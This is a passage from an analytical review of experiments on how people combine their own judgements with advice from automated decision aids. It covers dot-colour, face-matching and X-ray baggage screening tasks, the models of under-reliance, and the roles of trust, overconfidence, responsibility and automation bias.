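If participants had been matching probabilities, they would hardly ever have overruled the aid. After the aid answered "orange", they would have called about 99% of the orange images and 94% of the blue ones orange, which corresponds to a c of about −1.9. After it answered "blue", c would have been about 2.0.

The measured cutoffs were much closer to zero, at roughly −0.5 and 0.6. A person with a d′ of 2 and these cutoffs would overrule the aid about 100 times in 1,000 trials, compared with 14 under probability matching. Probability matching therefore predicts d′ nearly correctly but underestimates how often people overrule the aid by a factor of about seven.

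This is possible because d′ reflects the balance of good and bad overrides rather than their number. Over 1,000 trials, probability matching results in a net loss of 6 correct answers. The person with the cutoffs corrects about 45 errors and introduces about 54, for a net loss of 9 or 10.

The coin-flip rule, by contrast, predicts cutoffs of about −0.8 and 0.9, which are fairly close to the measured ones, but its predicted d′ is too low.

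Even the match on d′ depends on how one averages. Participants were right about 90% of the time with the aid, which is closer to the coin flip's prediction of a little under 89% than to probability matching's prediction of nearly 93%. This is probably because people varied widely in how well they used the aid, which raises the average of individual d′ values. Probability matching predicts almost the same d′ for everyone, since it assumes everyone copies the aid nearly all the time.

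Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use probability matching to estimate roughly how sensitive people will be with a new aid. That seems risky for a poor aid. The rule predicts that a person who is right 84% of the time alone will drop to about 70% with an aid that is right 60% of the time. But in a later experiment in Bartlett's thesis, people came close to the best possible sensitivity with such an aid, so they can't have followed it on 60% of trials.

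### Too little shift or occasional deference?

None of the seven fixed rules fitted both d′ and the cutoffs, so Bartlett and McCarley fitted four models to the participants' answers. Two of the models had settings that could vary from person to person. In the contingent criterion model, the two cutoffs could take any value. In the deferral model, a person who disagrees with the aid gives way with some fixed probability. The coin flip and probability matching are special cases of the deferral model, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.93. The other two models were "best decides" and the "either" rule.

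They compared the fits using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for complexity. A lower DIC is better, and a difference of 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence for the model with the lower value.

| Model | DIC |
|---|---|
| "Either" rule | 4120 |
| Best decides | 2652 |
| Deferral, spread of rates estimated | 2377 |
| Contingent criterion | 2375 |
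| Deferral, rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2374 |

"Best decides" does badly because it requires everyone less sensitive than the aid to copy the aid's verdict every time, and people didn't. The last three are too close to tell apart.

In the contingent criterion model, the average cutoffs were −0.54 after "orange" (95% interval −0.70 to −0.39) and 0.60 after "blue" (0.45 to 0.76). The ideal cutoffs were −1.19 and 1.19. These ideal cutoffs are less extreme than the ±1.32 that would be ideal for a person with a d′ of 2, probably because the average participant was slightly more sensitive than that.

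Bartlett and McCarley tentatively prefer the contingent criterion model because they find it more plausible. The deferral model fitted best when people's rates of deferring to the aid were spread evenly from almost never to almost always. They find it unlikely that people would have no common tendency. The contingent criterion model's cutoffs, by contrast, seemed to them to show participants "unanimously" relying on the aid too little.

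Both halves of this argument are weaker than they look. The interval of −0.70 to −0.39 is for the *average* cutoff. If the fit used all 108 participants, an interval that wide implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of around 0.8, some of it from measurement error. The ideal is only 0.65 from the average, so some participants may well have reached or passed it.

The even spread of deferral rates is doubtful too. The fitted parameter for how tightly people cluster has a minimum of 2, which means no clustering, and its 95% interval ran from 2.00 to 2.00. Data from about a hundred people could hardly give such an exact estimate. If Bartlett and McCarley put their prior on the amount by which the parameter exceeds 2, as is common in such models, then nearly all of the prior's weight was at "no clustering" before they added any data. An even spread would also mean that people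 gave way in half of their disagreements on average, but they would have had to give way in about two thirds to be right 90% of the time.

All four models also assume that people judged the images equally well in both blocks. If participants looked less carefully once they had seen the aid's answer, the models would have wrongly shown this as poor cutoffs or a lower rate of deference.

### What the ratings added

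The aid's ratings were probably far more informative than participants realized. A rating of 2.14 means odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid is right, while a rating of 0.1 means odds of about 1.35 to 1. Participants were told only that higher ratings were more likely to be correct.

Yet the ratings made no visible difference. The aid raised d′ by 0.07 more in the second experiment, which had no ratings, than in the first, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.41. Adding points in the third experiment also made little difference. The improvement was 0.10 larger than in the first, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.47. The points were a weak incentive, though, because someone who copied the aid through the aided block could expect about 433 points, someone who was right 90% of the time got 400, and both were paid ten dollars.

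Bartlett and McCarley conclude from this that participants seem to have disregarded the ratings entirely. The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because the interval includes improvements in d′ from the ratings of up to 0.27, which is most of the third of a unit that perfect use could have added.

 

A more direct test would be whether participants overruled low ratings more often than high ones, which Bartlett and McCarley do not report.

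However people used the ratings, they missed an easy gain. Bartlett and McCarley describe a simple rule in which the person goes with the aid when its rating is high and with their own judgement when it is low. For a person with a d′ of 2, the best dividing line is a rating of about 0.56, which leaves about 15% of trials to the person. The team is then right 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the best possible use of binary advice. The line need not be exact, since the team still scores above 94.5%, and so beats the aid, with any line between 0.3 and 1.

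Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people were saving effort. The rating appeared before the image, so using it meant reading a number, remembering it and comparing it with an impression of colour, a hundred times. They doubt that people failed because they couldn't find the right weights, since equal weights do almost as well. Changing the format of the ratings did not solve the problem in a later study.

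Earlier research on graded advice was mixed. Bartlett and McCarley cite six studies in which it led to better performance than binary advice and two in which it did not. The six include one with a four-level alarm and one with an aid that ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale. Those aids sorted their evidence into a few levels, which may be easier to use than a number with two decimals.

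### Using difficulty to separate the strategies

Since the dot images were all about equally hard, the experiments could not reveal whether people overruled the aid mainly when the evidence was strong. In *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, Tikhomirov and colleagues replaced the images with numbers. Participants in two experiments saw readings that varied by chance and judged whether they came from a signal or a noise state, with advice from a binary aid. One group had an easier version than the other. (The published abstract attributes the difference in difficulty to the average readings, and the 2022 preprint to their standard deviation. Either would change how much the signal and noise readings overlap.)

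Varying the task's difficulty can help researchers distinguish between strategies, as a calculation with the dot-task aid shows. If a person makes half the ideal cutoff shift and a harder task lowers their own d′ from 2 to 1, their cutoffs should move outwards from ±0.66 to ±1.32. If they instead copy the aid on a random half of trials and ignore it on the rest, their measured cutoffs would move slightly inwards, from about ±0.81 to ±0.71. The two strategies therefore look similar at a single level of difficulty but quite different when two levels are compared. Someone who kept the same cutoffs whatever the difficulty would be harder to classify, so researchers still have to fit the whole pattern of answers.

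Tikhomirov and colleagues fitted three models. In the first, people only shifted their cutoff. In the second, they deferred to the aid on some trials. In the third, they chose at random between these two strategies on every trial. The third model fitted best, and the researchers concluded that people use detection aids inefficiently in more than one way.

Bartlett and McCarley never tested a mixture of deference and cutoff shifts, which might help explain the tie in the dot experiments. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 copied the aid on one trial in five and used cutoffs of only ±0.30 on the others. Their measured cutoffs would be about ±0.58 and they would be right 90% of the time, very close to what participants did. Cutoff shifts alone predict too high a score, about 92%, and deference alone predicts too low a score, about 87%. Other combinations would fit as well, including ones with cutoffs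 that vary from trial to trial, so this result suggests only that the mixture is a reasonable candidate.

If the mixture is right, people use their own evidence even less skilfully than the average cutoffs suggest. The whole shortfall then comes from the trials on which they don't copy the aid. On those trials, they move their cutoffs by much less than half of the ideal distance, and in the example by less than a quarter.

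A mixture model includes both simpler models as special cases, so it can always fit at least as closely as they do. A better fit therefore supports the mixture only if the comparison penalizes its extra flexibility. Copying the aid also has the same effect as using a cutoff so extreme that no reading could cross it, so the data may show that people's reliance changes from trial to trial without showing that they switch between two distinct strategies.

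### Teams of two people

In McCarley's comparison, human pairs were more efficient than human-automation teams, which suggests that people are not simply bad at combining opinions from any source. He describes the result as strong disuse of automation.

Part of that difference could arise even if people are no more reluctant to rely on machines than on other people, because ignoring a more sensitive partner loses a larger share of the team's possible sensitivity. If two people each have a d′ of 2, their combined d′ can be at most 2.83, so a person who ignores their partner completely still achieves 71% of the maximum. A person with the same d′ who ignores an aid with a d′ of 3 achieves only 55% of the maximum, which is 3.61. A fairer comparison would pair people with an aid no more sensitive than a human colleague.

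Two people can also discuss a disagreement, and either can change their mind, whereas the aid gave its answer and certainty once. So a gap between human-human and human-aid teams may reflect this discussion as much as people's attitude toward the aid.

### From students to professionals

The dot task is simple enough to rule out overlapping evidence and ignorance of the aid's accuracy as the main reasons for the shortfall. Participants also learned after every trial whether they were right, which airport screeners and radiologists usually don't, and this feedback should have made it easier to use the aid well.

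But they had little time to benefit from the feedback. In 150 aided trials, including practice, a participant would have seen the aid make about ten mistakes. That is very few from which to learn how often their own strong impressions are right when the aid disagrees. People might rely on the aid more after several thousand trials than they did in a 45-minute session.

The instructions may also have discouraged people from copying the aid. They told participants to use it to help make their decisions, reminded them that they were free to disagree, and ended with "Use your own best judgement." A student who has volunteered for an experiment on judging colours could reasonably think the experimenter doesn't want them to repeat the computer's answer a hundred times. Also, nothing of value depended on the answers. A professional who has to answer for a missed tumour has more reason to be accurate,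 but may also have more reason to rely on their own judgement.

The order of the advice and the image could also matter. Bartlett and McCarley showed the advice first to give people time to read it and because the contingent criterion model assumes that order. They cite an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whichever came first. In many workplaces, however, people examine the case and form an opinion before they consult the aid, then have to decide whether to give that opinion up.

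The d′ gap of 0.29 is thus specific to these conditions, and a designer should not expect the same gap in a hospital. The tendency to shift too little has better support, because Meyer and others found it with different tasks and aids. The evidence for particular strategies is narrower, because McCarley worked on the dot experiments, the numerical ones and the comparison with human pairs. A test of the mixture model by another laboratory, with experienced inspectors and many more trials, would be especially informative.

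## Trust, self-confidence and responsibility as sources of poor reliance

The instructions for the dot task stated that the aid was right 93% of the time, yet people moved their cutoffs only about half as far as they should have. A common explanation is that people rely on an aid when they trust it more than their own judgement, and otherwise do the task themselves. This idea comes from work by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s.

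Someone who judged both abilities correctly would in effect follow the "best decides" rule and never score below the aid. On this account, people who do score below it underrate the aid or overrate themselves. Overconfidence seems a likely cause, since people often overrate their own decisions, especially on hard tasks.

### One aid better than the person, one worse

An experiment published in 2019 tested the hypothesis directly. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of vertical bars whether a product was faulty. Half the products were faulty. The researchers chose the lengths to give people a d′ of about 1.68, and participants working alone averaged 1.79. One second after the bars appeared, an aid displayed either a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass". Half the participants had an aid with a d′ of 2.6, which was right 90% of the time. The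 other half had an aid with a d′ of 1.05, which was right 70% of the time.

Participants did 60 practice trials and 60 test trials alone, then 80 practice trials and 200 test trials with the aid. During practice, they all saw after each answer whether they were right. In the test blocks, only half still got this feedback, which made four groups of 20. Participants gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a lottery for a small cash prize.

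| Aid | Feedback during test | Aid's d′ | Person alone | Team | Best possible team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.48 | 2.9 |
| Better | No | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 2.9 |
| Worse | Yes | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.61 | 2.0 |
| Worse | No | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.60 | 2.0 |

The last column is calculated from the contingent criterion model and assumes that the person and the aid err independently.

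Without feedback, people with the better aid did not do reliably better than people working alone, and they scored 0.60 below the aid. Feedback raised the team's score to 2.48, which was 0.12 below the aid. The published test statistics imply that this remaining gap is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. They also imply that individual scores varied nearly three times as much without feedback as with it. Some people without feedback probably used the aid well while others hardly used it.

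With the worse aid, people scored below their own unaided level, with or without feedback. They still did far better than the aid, so this isn't a shortfall, but they would have done better to ignore it. The researchers also argued that the worse aid could not have raised anyone's sensitivity. That is wrong if its errors were independent of the person's, because someone who gave its verdicts a little weight could have reached a sensitivity of about 2.0.

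People gave some weight to both the better aid and the worse one. The trust-against-confidence rule predicts neither result. Under that rule, people would have copied the better aid and scored 2.6, and ignored the worse one and scored 1.8.

Giving the worse aid too much weight does not fully explain the loss it caused, either. To lower the team's d′ to 1.6 by shifting cutoffs alone, people would have needed cutoffs of about ±1.35, nearly three times the ideal distance. But they shifted their cutoffs less with the worse aid than with the better one, and cutoffs of ±1.35 with the better aid would have given a d′ of about 2.9.

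Random deference fits better. Someone who copied the worse aid on about one trial in five and ignored it on the rest would score 1.6. With the better aid, they would score 2.0 by copying it on about three trials in ten and 2.48 by copying it on nearly nine in ten. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the aided block always came last and was more than three times as long as the unaided one.

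### Did trust predict reliance?

Participants rated their confidence in their decisions after working alone, and their trust in the aid after practising with it, both on a five-point scale. Confidence averaged about 3.5, and trust averaged 3.35 for the better aid and 2.53 for the worse one. Trust in the better aid was therefore rated about the same as self-confidence, although the aid was clearly more sensitive than the participants. The two ratings measure different things, so their similarity doesn't prove that people thought the aid was only as good as they were.

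Trust after practice correlated with how far people shifted towards "pass" when the aid displayed green (r = 0.31) and with the team's d′ (r = 0.32). It did not correlate with how far they shifted when the aid displayed red. Confidence after working alone correlated with none of these measures. The researchers took this as evidence that trust predicts how people use an aid but self-confidence does not.

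The evidence for trust is weaker than it looks, because the correlations pool people who used different aids. Those with the better aid trusted it more, relied on it more and scored higher. Based on the published test statistics, this difference between the groups alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3 between trust and team d′, even if trust made no difference among people with the same aid.

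The effect of feedback is also hard to explain by trust. Feedback made people follow the better aid more, but the analysis found no significant effect on reported trust, although the paper's abstract says that feedback raised it.

People also don't seem to have simply learned from feedback who was right when they disagreed with the aid. If errors were independent, the better aid was right in about two thirds of disagreements, and the worse aid was wrong in about two thirds. Feedback was therefore about equally informative in both cases, but people's scores improved only when the aid was usually right in disagreements.

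### Knowing that the aid is better

In the first of two experiments with a similar inspection task, Douer and Meyer paired 60 students with aids of different quality. One group, whose task was set for a d′ of 1, reached 2.0 with an aid whose d′ was 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the items and copy the aid. The gap between their two cutoffs was 2.0, but the ideal was 3.9. By Douer and Meyer's measure, they contributed 46% of the decision, compared with 12% for an ideal user.

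Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's. Their ratings suggest that they noticed the better aid was more accurate than they were, though they may not have realized by how much. On a seven-point scale, the less accurate participants rated their own ability 4.5 on average, while participants as a whole rated the better aid 5.4. They also acknowledged that they had contributed less with the better aid.

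*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) supports the same point more clearly, with a larger sample. In the study, 160 people in the United States judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with a simulated face recognition system, which was wrong on two. The instructions gave its accuracy as 95%, and the analysis included only people who could recall this at the end. Average accuracy was 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the aid.

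These participants were underconfident. After the unaided block, they estimated their own accuracy at 64% on average, which was 18 percentage points too low. They estimated the aid's accuracy at 88%. Most of them (134 of 160) said the aid was better at the task than they were. If people simply relied on whichever they thought was better, most of these participants would have accepted every verdict the aid gave, but only eight did.

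Before the aided block, participants expected to be right 81.5% of the time with the aid's help, and 127 of them expected to score below the 95% they could have achieved by copying it. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have known they would overrule the aid when it was correct. Alternatively, participants may not have connected the aid's stated accuracy with their own likely score, or may just have given a modest guess.

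Trust did make some difference in Carragher and colleagues' experiment. Participants rated their trust in the aid and their self-confidence from 0 to 10 before the aided block. Trust minus self-confidence correlated at 0.32 with how much of the possible improvement each person achieved, while trust alone correlated at 0.18 and self-confidence alone at −0.17. Everyone had an equally accurate aid, so these correlations avoid the problem with the pooled correlations in the feedback experiment. A correlation as small as the one for self-confidence is easy to miss with 80 people, so the null result in the feedback experiment does not rule it out.

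Even so, relative trust doesn't explain most of the variation between people. The 130 participants who said they trusted the aid had a median improvement of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. Both groups still scored lower than the aid on average. The study measured trust but did not manipulate it, so it can't show that making someone more trusting would raise their score.

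After the unaided block, people's confidence in their face matching was also almost unrelated to how well they had just done (a correlation of 0.09). *Leaving money on the table* found that people do not rely on an aid enough when the task gets harder. One reason may be that they do not notice their own answers getting worse.

### The people who matched or beat the aid

Of the 160 participants in the face-matching study, 74 scored at least 95% with the aid, which was itself 95% accurate. Of these, 37 scored exactly 95%, 22 scored 97.5%, and 15 got all 40 pairs right. Among the 37 who matched the aid's accuracy, eight had accepted all of its answers, and another eight had corrected both of its errors but overruled two correct answers. The other 21 must have corrected one error and introduced one.

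Luck explains some of these high scores. If everyone had the same 91.3% chance of being right on every pair, about 31% of people would score 95% or more over 40 pairs, and about 3% would score 100%. The actual figures were 46% and 9%, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them. The successful participants had also been more accurate on their own (85.7% against 79.2% for the rest), and people who scored well with the aid trusted it more. Carragher and colleagues infer that the best users combine skill at the task with trust in the aid.

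That seems reasonable, since a person needs skill to spot the aid's errors and trust to accept its correct answers. But these participants were identified by their scores on a single short test, so we don't know whether they could beat the aid again with different faces. Carragher and colleagues also note that the task was easier than they had intended.

### Doubts about an imperfect aid

In-Mind's article offers several explanations for the shortfall and cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on why highly reliable aids often lead to poor results. One explanation is that people underestimate the aid's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics.

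In the face-matching study, the average estimate of the aid's accuracy was 88%, below the stated 95%, but the median was 95%, so at least half of the participants gave the stated figure or a higher one. Underestimation also has to be severe to explain how little people shift their criterion. In the contingent criterion model, the ideal shift is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that the aid is right. Someone who believed that a 95% accurate aid was right 88% of the time would still make about two thirds of the ideal shift. To justify making only half of it in the dot task, a participant would have to believe that the 93% accurate aid was right 79% of the time, which is less often than they were right themselves.

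People may say they accept a reliability figure and then fail to act on it. Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important sources of information. They told one group that the system was 100% reliable, a second 90% and a third 80%, and gave a fourth group no figure.

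Only the people who thought the system was perfect followed it systematically. Their median score rose to 100%, and they took half as long and looked at half as many sources. In the other three groups, the system hardly changed where people looked, and the teams scored below the system's own reliability. A 90% reliable aid should still be worth following for someone who does much worse alone, but people seem to have treated "not perfect" as a reason to go back to deciding for themselves.

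With 36 people in four groups, the study provides little evidence about the difference between 80% and 90%. The contrast with 100% is more useful, because people have no reason to check a perfect aid, whereas checking one that can be wrong is sensible.

In-Mind also reports that people are more likely to dismiss the same advice if they think it comes from an AI rather than a person. This bias could add to the problem, but the problem can occur without it. In the face-matching study, 126 of the 160 participants initially said they would rather partner with the face recognition system than with another person, and the average team still did worse than the system alone.

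### The wish to contribute

If most people know that the aid is better and still overrule it, they may not be deciding by which of the two is better. The researchers who ran the feedback experiment came to this view after expecting overconfidence to explain disuse. Overconfidence could not explain why people also followed an aid that was worse than they were. The researchers propose that people see the work as a joint effort in which the aid assists them with their own task, and so feel they ought to contribute something and make some use of the help.

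The idea draws on a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer, in which people took advice from other people. Experts accepted about 20% of the advice that novices gave them, apparently because they didn't want to reject it completely. Novices had the most to gain from advice, but they accepted no more than about 40% of it, whoever gave it. People in the feedback experiment similarly gave a bad aid too much weight and a good aid too little, which can be explained without assuming any special distrust of machines.

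In-Mind lists the same motive first among its explanations. The person who makes the decision, rather than the aid's developers, is often legally and ethically responsible for it, as in a hospital or at a border. Simply approving the aid's answer feels wrong to that person, even where it would give the best results.

Other people's views may add to the pressure. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) considers operators who rightly followed every alert from an automated system. By its measure, they had no causal responsibility for the outcome because the system's output fully determined their actions, but senior managers saw them as much more responsible. Operators who expect to be held responsible for the system's mistakes have a reason to intervene, though the finding is about managers' views and does not show that operators act on them.

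The wish to contribute is a good candidate for explaining poor reliance, but so far the support for it is mostly indirect. The feedback experiment did not measure how responsible people felt or whether they wanted to contribute, and the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results. The explanation must also fit Starke and Baber's finding that participants readily deferred to the aid once they believed it was perfect. People may feel obliged to contribute only when they might be able to help. In the feedback experiment, telling people whether they were right also made them follow the better aid far more, so whatever held them back without feedback was fairly easy to overcome.

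Sharing responsibility with automation may instead make people accept its advice more readily. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, which deals with software for choosing job applicants, describes how people who share a task feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave part of it to their partners, including automated ones (diffusion of responsibility). In the experiment, telling people that they were responsible did not make them check the system's output more, but telling them that it could make errors did.

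The effect of higher stakes is just as unclear. Harvey and Fischer's participants took more advice when the task was important, but in a 2016 experiment with an automated aid, people did more of the work themselves as the risk increased. To explain reliance by responsibility, we would therefore need to know when people respond by doing more themselves and when they respond by relying more on help, which none of these studies establishes.

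### Accepting wrong advice

The opposite worry, that people rely too much on automation, also has a long history. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) call this tendency automation bias. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on healthcare, they note that most studies find better overall performance with decision aids, but that people often fail to recognize the new errors these aids can introduce. A closely related problem is complacency, in which someone stops monitoring a system properly because it nearly always works. Both are most likely with very reliable aids, since a person who checks such an aid will almost never find anything wrong.

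The face-matching study found clear signs of automation bias as well as the shortfall. Participants who trusted the aid were right 53% of the time when it showed them a wrong answer, compared with 78% when they judged comparable pairs alone. Among participants who didn't trust the aid, accuracy fell from 78% to 67%. Trust made people worse at catching the aid's errors, although it also helped them keep its right answers.

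The averages show how one person can make both mistakes in the same session:

| | Pairs | Followed the aid | Overruled the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 38 | 35.4 | 2.6 |
| Aid wrong | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

These figures follow from the published averages. The typical participant overruled two or three of the aid's right verdicts and corrected one wrong one, a net loss of about one and a half pairs out of 40. They accepted nearly half of the aid's errors, which is misuse, and overruled about 7% of its right verdicts, which is disuse. Both can occur together because the person can't see which verdicts are wrong. Participants were about eight times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one, but with an aid that was 95% accurate, they needed to be 19 times as likely to do as well as the aid alone.

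The team scored below the aid only because participants overruled some of its correct answers. Even if they had caught both of the aid's errors, but still overruled the same correct answers, they would have averaged 93.5%, below the aid's 95%. To match the aid while correcting one error, they could overrule only one of its 38 correct answers.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for airline pilots, attributes teams' failure to outperform their better member to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance can explain this failure only when the person is better than the aid, as with the 70% aid in the inspection task.

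Automation bias can still be the more serious problem in practice. An employer who hires an inspector to catch the aid's errors gains nothing if the inspector approves everything the aid decides. An aid that was right 95% of the time in testing may do much worse after the camera is changed or a new kind of forgery appears. A complacent user would keep following the aid as its accuracy fell, while someone who still looked at the faces might notice that something had gone wrong.

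## Face matching, baggage screening and other AI-aided decisions

The dot task could misrepresent the shortfall, because people may weigh an aid's advice differently when they judge faces or luggage. Face matching is a useful test because border officers already do it with automated help. Before the study of trust in face matching, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reported five preregistered experiments with a total of 608 people in the UK.

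### Five face-matching experiments

Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with a line of advice such as "Computer says: same". Half of the pairs in each set matched. A control group saw the word "offline" instead of advice.

Carragher and Hancock simulated the aids but based them on a real face recognition network. In the first four experiments, the aids made their errors on the pairs that were hardest for the network to classify. Each aid made a fixed number of errors, so unlike in the dot task, its score did not vary by chance between participants. The next table gives the results for the accurate aids.

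| Experiment | Aid's d′ | d′ alone | d′ with aid | Aid's PC | PC alone | PC with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: verdict only | 3.96 | 1.67 | 2.34 | 0.976 | 0.755 | 0.835 |
| 1b: verdict and similarity score | 3.96 | 1.63 | 2.52 | 0.976 | 0.762 | 0.866 |
| 2a: accuracy stated | 2.93 | 1.70 | 2.28 | 0.929 | 0.766 | 0.840 |
| 2b: accuracy not stated | 2.93 | 1.55 | 2.08 | 0.929 | 0.743 | 0.812 |
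| 3: aid errs on easy pairs | 2.62 | 1.58 | 2.27 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.829 |
| 3: aid errs on hard pairs | 2.62 | 1.67 | 2.13 | 0.905 | 0.765 | 0.831 |

The aids raised sensitivity in every case, by 0.71 to 1.28 standard deviations. The control groups did not improve, so practice can't explain the gains. But every team scored below its aid, by 0.35 to 1.62 in d′ and 7 to 14 percentage points in accuracy.

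In the first experiment, the aid was right on 82 of the 84 pairs and the average participant was right on about 70. Participants could correct at most two errors, so they must have overruled 12 to 14 of the aid's right answers on average. They had been told that the aid was 97.6% accurate, and the analysis left out anyone who could not recall this at the end.

More accurate aids did not produce clearly more accurate teams. The aids were 90.5% to 97.6% accurate, but the teams were only 81% to 87% accurate. Each experiment had different participants, so small differences between the teams mean little. Still, the gap between the aid's accuracy and the team's was larger with the best of these aids than with the worst, as one would expect if people do not increase their reliance enough when an aid improves.

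Telling participants the aid's exact accuracy did not significantly change their performance either. Those told only that the aid would be right on "most" trials did about as well as those told it was right on 93%.

The similarity scores in Experiment 1b ran from 0 to 1, and the aid classified pairs scoring above 0.50 as "same". Its two errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the cutoff than any of its correct answers. Someone who reversed the aid's verdict whenever the score was that close, and copied it otherwise, would have got all 84 pairs right. Participants could not have known that this rule would work perfectly, but they knew the cutoff, and a score near it is an obvious reason for doubt. They did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the verdict.

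### Errors that people should catch

If a person and an aid struggle with the same faces, the person will rarely be able to correct the aid. People and the real network did tend to struggle with the same pairs to some extent. On matching pairs, people's accuracy correlated at 0.56 with the network's similarity ratings. On pairs that showed different people, where a higher rating is less accurate, the correlation was −0.27, which indicates a weaker overlap.

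In Experiment 3, Carragher and Hancock removed this obstacle by giving one group an aid whose eight errors were all on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. They expected this group to beat the aid. A participant who corrected those eight errors and accepted the aid's other answers would have scored 100%.

The group averaged 83%, compared with 90.5% for the aid. If participants corrected even half of the aid's errors, they must also have overruled about ten of its correct answers. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the aid labelled them wrongly, so participants did not catch all of its errors.

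The evidence for a shortfall is weaker in this condition than in the others. The gap in d′ was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.62, and the group had only 38 people. But even a very small gap would be surprising here, given how much the participants could have added.

In the first experiment, correct advice helped most on the pairs that people had found hardest alone. The correlation between a pair's unaided accuracy and its improvement was −0.70, compared with −0.36 in the control group, where the correlation reflects only practice and chance. People may therefore have deferred more when they were unsure, although hard pairs also leave more room for improvement. Being good at the task did not help people use the aid, since a person's unaided sensitivity was almost unrelated to how much they gained (r = −0.11).

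The participants were members of the public who earned £2.50, and border officers might take more care, but officers who match faces for a living are often no better at it than untrained people. The aids' errors were also artificial. The real network classified all 168 pairs correctly, so overruling it on this test would always have reduced accuracy.

### How inefficient were the teams?

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed these data by comparing the teams with benchmark models, as in the dot experiments. The teams were highly inefficient, and their performance was closest to that of the least efficient models.

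According to the published averages, participants in the six conditions closed 36% to 50% of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the aid's. The coin-flip rule would have closed half of it, so on average they did no better than the rule.

Participants covered about 64% of the distance in the dot task and about 71% in the later study of trust, which used an easier set of faces and a 95% accurate aid. People therefore don't always use the aid poorly in face matching, and the difficulty of the pairs may partly explain the difference.

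### Knives in X-ray images

Unlike face matching, baggage screening involves searching for a small target among clutter. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) asked people to look for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with and without a text message giving the verdict of a 93% reliable aid.

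In all three experiments, the teams' performance was again closest to that of the coin-flip rule, the least efficient model tested. They did much worse than teams in the abstract task. For example, if people working alone were right 80% of the time, a team following the rule would be right 86.5% of the time, well below the aid's accuracy.

The experiments varied when the aid's verdict appeared, how sure participants could be of what the target looked like, and how often knives appeared. Performance was similar throughout, so the dot-task shortfall is less likely to have come from showing the advice before the image.

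Search may make the aid harder to use well because failing to find a knife is weak evidence that the bag is safe. People can be fairly sure of a knife they see, but they can miss one by looking in the wrong place, so a warning from the aid should count for a lot when they have found nothing. If they treat an unsuccessful search as good evidence that the bag is safe, they will overrule many correct warnings. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

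### Certified screeners and novices

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified airport screeners with 30 students. Participants inspected 265 images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid that could mark the whole bag or put a red frame around the suspicious item, and they could switch it off.

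| | d′ without aid | d′ with aid | Targets correctly located without aid | Targets correctly located with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 | 74% | 78% |
| Novices | 1.15 | 1.49 | 42% | 57% |

The aid helped the novices but made no measurable difference to the screeners' d′. However, with only 15 people in each cell, the difference between these two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

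Chavaillaz and colleagues gave the aid's reliability as 75% but did not report its d′. The 75% figure understates the accuracy of the aid's yes-or-no answers. The aid never missed a target, and half of its errors were "miscues", in which it framed the wrong object in a bag that did contain a weapon. On those trials, someone who only had to say whether a weapon was present would still have been right to follow the aid.

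If the 75% applies to all images, the aid's yes-or-no answers had a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 25%, which gives a proportion correct of 0.875. The aid's d′ is infinite without a correction and about 3.3 with the 1/(2N) correction. The screeners' average d′ and criterion with the aid correspond to a proportion correct of about 0.87, and the novices' to about 0.76. The novices were therefore much less accurate than the aid, while the screeners roughly matched its accuracy but did not match its d′.

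The screeners could have done better by accepting every "no target" and using the best cutoff after each warning. In the contingent criterion model, they would then have been right about 94% of the time, assuming that their evidence was independent of the aid's. But they had been told only that the aid might sometimes fail, so they couldn't have known that "no target" was always right. Three of the 15 screeners chose to work without the aid.

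The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the novices did, both when it warned of a target (76% against 58%) and when it reported none (96% against 88%). Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts are better at judging how reliable the aid is. But agreement alone doesn't show who was following the aid. Most of its answers were right, so a simpler explanation is that people who are good at the task will often agree with it, even without looking at its advice.

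### What the 2024 review compared

These experiments all used visual tasks and aids chosen by a few groups of researchers. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues is much broader, covering 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported separate results for the human, the AI and the team.

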